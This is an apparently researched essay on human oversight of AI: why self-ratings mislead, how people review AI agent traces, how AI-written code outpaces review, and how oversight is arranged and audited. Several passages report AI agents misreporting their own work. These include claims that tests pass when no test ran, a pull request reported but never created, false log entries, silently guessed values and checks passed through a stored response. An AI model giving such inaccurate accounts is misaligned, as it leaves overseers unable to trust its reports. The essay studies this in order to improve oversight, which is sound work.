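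Many studies of language models' explanations now use other language models as the test subjects. In one, Mayne and colleagues found that the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the observer model's wrong predictions. Such a test is cheap and shows whether an explanation contains useful information, but not whether a tired employee in a hurry would find it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors, which is a better design for drawing conclusions about people.

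On the whole, the newer work does not change the earlier conclusions. People usually do better with AI than alone, but evidence that explanations help them find the AI's mistakes is still limited to particular tasks and designs.

### Why self-ratings mislead

The easiest test is to ask people whether they understand, but their answers are unreliable. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the illusion of explanatory depth, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and many were surprised at how little they knew.

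The drop was much smaller for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures, such as how to cook a dish. People quickly notice when they cannot name a capital. With a device, they can see some of the parts and know what it is for, and they may mistake this for knowing how it works. They also rarely have to explain how a device works to anyone. A chart of the factors behind a credit score may likewise make an employee think they understand the system, because they recognise every label and can say what the system does.

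Technical training does not reliably prevent misunderstanding. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used two popular interpretability tools, one of them based on Shapley attribution. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues summarise the study as finding that data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools.

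Ratings of explanations are not much better at measuring understanding. Hase and Bansal asked their students, on a scale from 1 to 7, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Higher ratings did not reliably go with more accurate counterfactual predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with anything from a 2.9-point fall in accuracy to a 5.2-point rise. An explanation that combined several methods was among the best rated, but it did not clearly improve prediction.

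User ratings are sometimes misleading. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An organisation that chose its interface by user survey would probably have rejected those designs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a small study of AI agents, found that a new interface helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. It also made them more confident when they missed an error.

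Self-ratings are still useful for showing whether people find a design tolerable, which matters because staff tend to work around tools they dislike. They are also informative when an examiner collects them alongside a real test, preferably after the person has tried to explain the system in her own words. If two employees both have a *d′* near zero, the one who rates her understanding at 2 out of 7 is likely to ask for help, while the one who rates it at 6 is likely to keep approving.

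## Reviewing what an AI agent did

An AI agent's work is harder to review than a credit score, which a bank employee can check against a single application, because the agent's answer may depend on dozens of earlier steps. The person who asked for the answer was probably doing something else while the agent worked, so she has to judge the work mainly from the agent trace.

### What a trace contains

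Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent uses a web browser, produces a fairly typical trace. It begins with the user's request and the agent's plan. It then lists each action, with a line or two on what the agent did and why, and includes a summary of each group of actions. The trace also includes regular screenshots of the browser and ends with the agent's final answer.

The screenshots are recordings, but most of the rest is text that the model wrote, which can be wrong about what happened. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the system, one user ordered a pizza with two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The user believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

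Many traces are too long for a person to read from beginning to end. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang et al., 2026) reports on 28 investigations by a research agent. On average, a run lasted 84 minutes and left 170 artifacts, which included the papers the agent retrieved and the hypotheses, experiments, findings and syntheses it produced. At one minute per artifact, a researcher would need almost three hours to review one run, about twice as long as the agent took to complete it.

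Longer sessions are also more likely to contain errors, and those errors are harder to find. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports that coding agents take a median of 59 actions per session. If each action had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 55% of 59-action sessions (0.99⁵⁹) would be free of errors. In most of the rest, the reviewer would be looking for one wrong action among 59.

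A single wrong step by an agent can invalidate its results. Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents, some for runs of more than 19 hours. One had discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another had noticed that one faulty condition in the code invalidated an entire experiment, but only because the result looked suspicious to someone who knew the field.

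Most people therefore read selectively. Of the 14 researchers who later tested Atlas, 13 said they usually skim a run's outputs and concentrate on those that seem important, and two said they read them in order. Skimming works if the important decisions stand out, but readers can miss a decision such as using a sample size of 20 because it looks like any other line of code.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

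Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

The first study looked at how people use the ordinary trace. Participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could change its plan or have it try again. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe website. The third task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The agent got this wrong in ten of 12 completed attempts.

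In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Washington State residents pay a different price, but only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside the state. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

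For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter ways to present a finished run:

- A **flowchart** showed the agent's main steps in order.
- A **citation** summary explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- A **specification** listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

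Participants saw nine answers, six of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They could also say they had too little information, which counted as right for some questions.

| Presentation | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

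The percentages of wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so the best and worst designs differ by six judgements. Each design had its own questions, and those for the flowchart may have been harder. People also spent longer on the specification, which could explain some of its advantage. The result is a good reason to test the specification further, but it doesn't prove that the specification works.

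In the third study, the researchers ran that test by adding the requirements and assumptions to the full trace, with each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The effect sizes are Hedges' *g*, as in the meta-analyses of people working with AI.

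| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The new interface apparently made participants faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors. Judging by the published averages, they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because they did better on right answers, two of which they had rejected when using the ordinary trace.

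All of these estimates are imprecise because so few people took part. The confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the true effect could be harmful or a large benefit. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it.

The setting also limits the results. The participants were used to technology, they tested only one agent, and in the two later studies every question was about finding information on the web. The researchers wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, whereas a real product would have to generate them and would make mistakes of its own. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Some participants said they would not take so much trouble in everyday use.

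### Why a reasonable process misled people

Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent's process had seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

An agent that makes a mistake has often followed a reasonable plan. To compare aquarium tickets with annual passes for four visits, anyone would look up the prices, multiply the ticket prices by four and subtract. A flowchart of the run could look identical whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it. A reviewer who asks whether she would have done the same is checking the plan, so she can miss a mistake in how the agent carried out one step.

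Some people also took the presence of evidence as a sign that the answer was right. In the third study, they tended to check easy things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal, for example, that the agent had guessed a price before multiplying it by four.

A trace also focuses its reader on the choices the agent made. One participant complained that people can check only the sources the agent chose, out of the many on the web. Lists of assumptions help because they show where the agent could have done something else. Another participant liked the specification because it was the only one of the three designs that showed what the agent could not find.

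But the specification has a weakness that may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers ticked off a requirement whenever the trace stated that the agent had met it, even if the statement was false. A reviewer could therefore see green ticks beside a wrong answer. This is realistic, since software that builds such a list from the agent's own account would repeat the agent's mistakes.

Hiding the process also caused problems for participants, who found the specification disjointed. They went back to the original trace eight times when using it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They needed the sequence of steps to make sense of the individual facts.

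### Newer interfaces

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn et al., 2026) tested whether a better display helps people follow an agent's run. Eight participants answered questions about two finished research runs, one in AgentGUI and the other in the dashboard that comes with the agent. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. Part of the accuracy gap comes from one participant who scored 50% with the dashboard.

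Participants answered questions such as how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and which commands it had run, and they were told where to look. The test therefore measures how easily people can reconstruct a run, which is closer to traceability than to understanding. Someone could answer all such questions about the aquarium run correctly and still accept the guessed price.

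Atlas is designed to show the agent's decisions, which is more difficult. It arranges a run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Each branch is a direction the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and researchers can click on it to read the agent's recorded reason. They can also start from a finding and follow links back to the experiment and the decision behind it.

Fourteen researchers each reviewed two agent runs on their own questions, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. They rated Atlas much higher for helping them understand what the agent had decided and why (a median of 6.0 versus 3.8), and 13 of them reported a lower workload with it. The chat log also contained the directions the agent had rejected or postponed, but participants often failed to find them among the rest of the text.

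Suh and colleagues did not measure whether participants noticed more mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin's third study is a reason for caution, because its participants also liked the new interface and felt more confident with it. Still, when six of Suh's participants kept using Atlas for about a week, it revealed at least one real error. One of them had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then saw in the tree that the agent had never retrieved the intended dataset.

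### What agents leave out of their own summaries

Many people read only the agent's closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with the recorded actions in 5,851 real coding sessions, most of them with Claude Code. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model that tried to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, using only the message, scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

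Brevity alone is not a fault, since a message that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The greater problem is what the messages do contain. About a third of the claims were about results, such as "all tests pass", which a reader most needs to check and often cannot check from the message. The researchers compared a sample of claims with the logs by hand:

| Claim in the agent's message | Relevant actions in the log |
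|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches through the test files, but no command that runs a test |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspect an automated build, but none that creates a pull request |
| "Committed merge resolution." | The merge, several edits, the commit and the upload |

A reader cannot tell from an incomplete message that something went wrong. Messages were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

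Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also argue that messages drift back towards the original plan when the agent departs from it. On average, agents never carried out 28% of the kinds of step they had planned. The researchers measured how much of a message's sequence of actions matched the plan and subtracted how much of it matched the log. This difference tended to be larger when agents strayed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55).

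However, part of that correlation is built into the measure. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so any part of the message that matches the plan also matches the log. The result can therefore be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, whether or not the message drifts. Drift remains plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

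### Pointing reviewers to the decisions that matter

Software can pick out the few decisions a person ought to check instead of summarising everything. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls these *verification points*. Each one states what the agent decided, its effect and what the user needs to confirm, and links to the supporting passages in the trace. For the aquarium task, a verification point might be: "The agent did not find a youth price and used an estimate. The saving depends on this estimate. Please confirm the price."

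Sun and colleagues tested whether AI models can find the decision that leads a user to object to an agent's work. They took 100 real coding sessions in which the user had eventually objected, cut each one off just before the objection, and asked eight models to identify the decision behind it. Given the plain trace, the models cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34–55% of the sessions. When the researchers grouped the trace into requests, actions and responses, each linked to its source, the range rose to 37–61%.

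For the three models examined in detail, the average success rate with the plain trace fell from 67% on the shortest third of the sessions to 42% on the longest third. These models therefore help people least with the traces that are hardest for them to read themselves. Newer models may do better. The benchmark scores only the models, so it does not measure whether people make better decisions when they are given verification points.

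In one of five trial runs with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the agent's checks of a connection to an outside service had all passed, but only because they reused a stored response. The agent disclosed that it had never contacted the service only when it had the review tool. The researchers chose the five runs as illustrations, so the runs do not show how often the tool would help.

### Debugging and answerability

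Developers mostly design traces for themselves. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which functions each one clearly described:

| Function | Documents that clearly describe it |
|---|---|
| Traces or monitoring | 37 |
| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 |
| A check that is independent of the agent | 4 |
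| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that traces serve debugging first and answerability second. A developer who wants to reproduce a failure needs the sequence of commands. But someone who received a message that an agent should not have sent needs to know who authorised it, which organisation is responsible and whether anyone can correct it, and a complete list of commands may contain none of this information.

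The audit shows what an outsider can learn from the documents about agents' controls, not how many agents lack them. Many of the documents were papers about what agents can do, which rarely need to describe an appeals procedure, and companies may have controls that they do not publish. The counts also depend on Shi and DiFranzo's choice of documents that were detailed about how agents run, and on coding done mostly by a single researcher.

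### AI-written code

Software development keeps some of the best records of any kind of work. A version control system such as Git stores every change line by line, with its author, its time and usually a short description. Developers typically submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code. If the change causes problems, they can *revert* it. If complete records were enough for understanding, developers should understand AI-written code very well.

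*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company approached that target in the tenth month, and by then it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply divided their work into smaller pieces.

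Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and neither did the share that needed fixing after the merge.

Some developers report that they no longer follow their own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These are individual remarks from people at companies that use AI unusually heavily. The paper also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin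 with developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average did not save a significant amount of time.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and people who read less code will notice fewer of the problems that cause no obvious failure. For another part of their benchmark, Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to existing programs, each of which altered what the program did but passed all its existing tests. One change made a scoring program accept answers with a similar meaning, when it had previously required an exact match. Developers would have no reason to revert that change until they noticed the higher scores and wondered about the cause.

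The flat rates are still some evidence that the quality of the code did not collapse, since a collapse would probably have shown some sign within ten months. AI appears to have doubled the output of a well-equipped company without a visible loss of quality. Because the share of changes reverted stayed constant while the number of changes doubled, someone also had to deal with twice as many reverts. But the rates of reverts and fixes don't measure whether the company's developers still understand the code. A company most needs someone who understands the code when something breaks, which is when the Anthropic employee's trouble started.

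A request to an agent in ordinary English leaves many decisions open, and the agent makes them. Relying on its code unread is therefore different from relying on the machine instructions a compiler produces, which hardly anyone inspects. A compiler follows an exact definition of the programming language, so the programmer has already decided what the program will do. Developers may not need to read every line an agent writes, but they do need to know about the decisions it made, which the record of changed lines contains only implicitly.

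### Choices for the designer of a review screen

Someone who must accept or reject an answer should probably see the outcome before the process, along with the requirements the outcome has to meet and the assumptions behind it. The evidence for this is thin, but the flowchart did worst at exposing wrong answers, and there is a good explanation for that result. The order of events is more useful to a developer looking for the cause of a known failure. In either case, the other view should be one click away, because people who saw only requirements lost track of how the agent had reached its answer.

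Errors are hard to find among the hundreds of correct steps in a full trace, while a summary can leave out the one step that was wrong. Linking each statement in a short summary to the recorded event behind it reduces this trade-off. The summary should prioritize what is easy to miss when the process looks sensible: values the agent estimated, information it looked for and did not find, changes to the method, and directions it abandoned. A claim that the tests pass should link to the command that ran them, and if there is no such command, the screen should show that. The amount of checking should also depend on the stakes, since few people will spend longer verifying an answer than it would take to find it themselves.

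Users must also be able to say what counts as good enough. One participant in the recipe task noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes, but was satisfied with the result. For a list of a patient's allergies, five out of six would be dangerous. Only the user knows whether a missing item matters, so she needs to see that one is missing.

Finally, the designer has to choose who writes the summary. Using the agent that did the work costs the least, but it is a poor choice because the agent may repeat its own mistaken belief that it ran the tests. A separate AI that works from the recorded events has a chance to notice if they contradict the agent's account. A telecommunications architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues similarly wants separate AI systems to generate code and the safeguards that check it, just as companies avoid having developers test their own work.

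A separate AI reviewer can still be unreliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported agents' claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. They found no support for 63 of the claims, but the model had judged 37 of those to be supported. The model came from the same family as most of the agents it judged, which may have made it more lenient, though they did not test this.

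AI reviewers can already do simpler checks well. AgentGUI includes an AI manager that compares an agent's files with its instructions and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In one experiment, a single round of this raised one small model's task completion rate from 44% to 78%, though the scoring program only checked whether the files were there, not whether their contents were right. This suggests dividing the work so that an AI checks that every required item is present and has a source, and a person judges the estimates and assumptions. Before relying on the AI's summaries, an organisation can test its reviewers on old traces with planted errors, with and without the summaries.

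## Arranging oversight and auditing it

A planner may see that tonight's roster is bad but be unable to stop it because the software has already sent it to the crews. To prevent harm, she needs enough understanding to recognise the error, a way to stop the roster, enough concentration to check it properly, and a reason to care whether it is good.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

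- **Causal power.** She can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives her none, and neither does an objection form that nobody reads.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is severely short of sleep may be unable to, as may someone whose job is so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
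- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other people involved. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use them to push down applicants of colour.

Sterz and colleagues list log files among the features that make a system easier to understand, and they expect such features to improve only one of these four, epistemic access. But training could help with all of them.

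The operator in the Tempe crash could brake and steer, so she had causal power, but she had almost no epistemic access to what the software was doing. Her phone use suggests poor intentions, and a long, uneventful shift alone probably weakened her self-control. A better display would have solved only some of these problems.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation that gives an overseer no real choice therefore cannot fairly blame her for the result. Overseers without a real choice seem to sense this. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash than participants who had such a choice.

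Record-keeping can make an overseer less willing to override a system. If a bank employee has to write a report when she overrides the system but not when she agrees with it, agreeing is less work and easier to defend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a reason in both cases. Conflicting roles can have a similar effect. If a hiring manager must both find the strongest candidates and correct unfair scores, correcting a score may mean inviting someone who looks weaker on paper, which can make her seem worse at finding strong candidates.

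### How automation erodes the skill to take over

Overseers can also lose skills they started with. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens in automated industrial plants. An experienced operator who adjusts a process by hand makes few corrections and brings the output smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may perform like a beginner when she takes over. She usually takes over when something has gone wrong and the task needs more skill than normal.

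Knowledge fades too, because people retain it by using it and seeing whether it works. An overseer who suddenly has to step in also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A planner who last built a roster a year ago and learns at nine in the evening that the software has failed is out of practice and does not know the current state of the roster.

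The operator also cannot be expected to watch closely in the meantime. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Plants therefore use alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. One traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them write a log. Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", so a complete handwritten log is poor evidence that the operator was paying attention.

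Her deepest objection is that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than people, then ask people to check it. An operator cannot follow a fast computer's decisions one by one, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail over the computer's.

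Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training for emergencies has to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice at work. An airline could have each planner build one roster a week without the software, though this would use up some of the time the software saves.

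Much of this concerns hand skills and split-second control, which a loan officer hardly needs, but the argument about knowledge applies better. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it, citing recent research on the erosion of expertise, including a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies.

### Three layers of oversight

One person can rarely meet all four conditions for every risk. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity that often involves several people, so an organisation has to assign it. They distinguish at least three layers. *Real-time* oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. *Systemic* oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system or the way people use it. *Compliance* oversight enforces the law and contracts.

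Each layer needs different records. In one of the framework's worked examples, radiologists use an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans:

| Layer | Who oversees | Records they use | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The tool's flags, confidence scores and highlighted regions; the patient's earlier scans and clinical details | Override the tool, look again, ask for a second opinion |
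| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Logs of the tool's outputs and doctors' responses, replays of cases, incident reports, IT tickets, processing times | Retrain the tool, restrict it to certain patients, suspend it |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Audit findings, certification records, reports of adverse events | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

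A radiologist has little use for a year of an AI tool's processing times while a patient waits, but the safety team needs them because a sudden change may mean that an update has altered the tool.

An AI system that scores recorded job interviews also shows why one layer of oversight is not enough. Its transcription gets worse when the sound is poor, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. A hiring manager can check the sound quality and transcription error rate for one applicant, and ignore the score if they are bad. But the manager can't tell from a single score that it is a few points too low. A technician who compares scores across groups of applicants may see the pattern, and a compliance officer can then decide whether it amounts to discrimination.

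Records have gaps at every layer of oversight. People with type 1 diabetes who use automated insulin pumps compare the suggested dose with how they feel and what they have just eaten. Their clinicians review the pump's data about every three months, but the data may not show illness or exercise. In air traffic control, the framework calls for logs of intermediate steps, such as the wind estimates behind a predicted flight path, so that experts can trace why a prediction was wrong.

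Gaube and colleagues also break monitoring and intervention into questions that an organisation can ask at each layer: whether the relevant information is available to the overseer, whether she can pick it out, whether she interprets it correctly, whether she is able to intervene, and whether the intervention would work in the time left. For example, a warning buried on the fourth screen is available, but she is unlikely to pick it out.

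The framework's developers tested it in a fairly limited way, by filling in a template for four fields. In the hiring case, this usefully exposed a risk that each of two overseers would leave the work to the other. But nobody measured whether the resulting arrangements prevented harm.

Real-time oversight may be impossible for AI agents that act faster than anyone can follow. The framework's developers suggest setting limits on such agents before release, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this is compatible with the AI Act. This approach leaves it unclear who is responsible, because the Act requires the deployer to assign overseers, while limits built into an agent are largely the provider's work.

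### The load on one overseer

Ana, the planner who caught 65% of the bad rosters and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones, took a test in which one roster in five was bad. At work, errors are usually rarer. Suppose that she checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and performs as she did in the test:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Correct outputs | 98 | 882 | 980 |
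| Total | 111 | 889 | 1,000 |

She raises 111 flags, 13 of them correct, and misses seven errors. In the test, 13 of her 21 flags were correct. Her ability is the same, but fewer than one in eight of her flags now identifies an error, and a colleague who has to recheck them may soon stop taking them seriously.

If Ana spends one minute on each output and ten more on each flagged one, the work takes about 35 hours. If that many outputs arrive every day, the airline needs five reviewers. Ana alone, working seven and a half hours a day, would have 27 seconds per output, including rechecks. She would probably start approving rosters without reading them, however well she understands the software.

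The airline could arrange the work differently:

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Flags to recheck | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planner checks everything | 13 | 111 | 35 |
| Two planners check everything separately, and either can flag | 18 | 204 | 67 |
| Software selects 200 suspicious outputs, and one planner checks those | 12 | 30 | 8 |

The second row assumes that the two planners make their mistakes independently. In practice they will tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the true gain is smaller. The third row assumes that the selected outputs include 18 of the 20 errors. Selecting outputs this way, which Sterz and colleagues also suggest, saves most of the work and lets about one more error through, but nobody sees the two errors that the software left out. To find out how many it leaves out, someone has to check a random sample of the outputs it did not select.

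All these figures are probably too favourable, because they assume that Ana stays as alert when one output in fifty is wrong as when one in five is. Research on vigilance gives little reason to expect that.

### The charge that oversight legitimises bad systems

Ben Green thinks that governments should stop relying on human overseers as a protection. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), written when he was at the University of Michigan, examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress that officials must keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

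His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically for the worse. They detained people whom the tool recommended releasing, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Newer evidence points the same way. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. (This is a share of the remaining errors, so the clinicians may still have made fewer errors with the AI than without it.)

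His second objection, which follows from the first, is that if overseers do not catch errors, requiring oversight makes a flawed system look safe and shifts the blame to whoever operated it. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief said that the technology had not failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation," although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the vendors had chosen to use the system, but the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer.

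Green finds the same problem in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis*. The court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing but not rely on them to determine a sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so courts have no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

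He is also suspicious of policies that treat frequent overrides as a sign of good oversight. If officials have to overrule a system often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". Humanwashing, named by analogy with greenwashing, means mentioning a person to make a system look safe. The phrase "human in the loop" once described a real circuit, such as the one between a remote vehicle and its operator, who receives information from its sensors and sends instructions back to its motors. A system that scores loan applications has no such circuit, so readers can't learn from the phrase what the employee sees, when she can step in, or whether stepping in makes any difference. Companies also have a legal reason to use the phrase, because some protections apply only to fully automated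 decisions.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person is supposed to have and whether any work shows that effect. If nobody can point to such an effect, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing. This test is sensible, but a claim can fail it even when the overseer is useful, because her employer may never have measured what she does.

### Replies to the charge

The evidence on overseers is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues describe a design in which the system proposes a set of answers that has a guaranteed minimum probability of including the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system proceeds alone. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and on certain tasks this made decisions more accurate. Green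 also sees promise in having people decide before they see the system's advice.

He also defines oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. This definition excludes the systemic and compliance layers, which put responsibility on people who can retrain or withdraw a system. That is much of what he wants. In one case, remote biometric identification, the AI Act also spreads the task by normally requiring two competent people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

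Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

Layers and better interfaces do not fully answer Green's second objection. A perfect overseer who corrected every false match would make it easier to defend a surveillance system that, in his view, no police force should have. Deciding whether to use a system at all is separate from overseeing it, and someone who works with the system every day is usually in no position to make that decision. Adding people can also reduce responsibility if each assumes that another is checking, as the hiring example showed.

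However, an organisation can meet his demand for evidence. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a method for approving AI agents for use in companies. The method either measures the success rate of human review or states it openly as an assumption. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly calls for "explicit tests of reviewing power" in place of assurances that a human is in the loop.

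### Checklists and tests

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to audit oversight. With a checklist, the auditor confirms, for example, that there is a stop button or that the overseer has received adequate training. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time, and the auditor records whether they detect and correct its errors.

A checklist takes little effort to use and suits features that are either present or absent. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes checks on whether a person can take control at any time and whether the system records its actions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's requirements into a checklist of questions for the makers of hiring software, developed with a bank's software and compliance teams. Working through the questions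 can reveal that the maker lacks information about a language model it bought from another company, in which case the employer's overseers will lack it too.

Checklists fail when a requirement concerns a person's abilities, such as resisting automation bias. Tests can measure these abilities, but they cost much more, need people who know how to run experiments, and may give results that don't apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest using both, for instance by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that, without standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. The auditor should therefore set the pass mark before the test.

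CEN's draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3:2026, goes beyond a list of equipment. CEN intends it mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, in any sector. It sorts oversight measures into three kinds: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. Its other clauses deal with:

- **risk and workload**, including how quickly someone must react, what happens when overseers are overloaded, and cases where no person could intervene in time;
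- **automation bias**, with one clause on making people aware of it and another on testing for it;
- **interpretation**, both support for the people who interpret outputs and material for training them;
- **intervention**, with separate functions for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and bringing the system to a safe state;
- **documentation**, in the instructions for use and the technical file.

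The separate clause on testing matters because Article 14 mentions only awareness of automation bias. One way to test for the bias is to give employees similar cases with and without the system's advice. If they approve 10% of bad applications on their own but 30% when the system recommends approval, the bad advice accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points.

An auditor of a bank's lending system could proceed as follows:

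1. Ask who can stop a refusal, then have that person stop one while the auditor watches.
2. Pick past decisions at random and have someone who did not build the system reconstruct them from the records.
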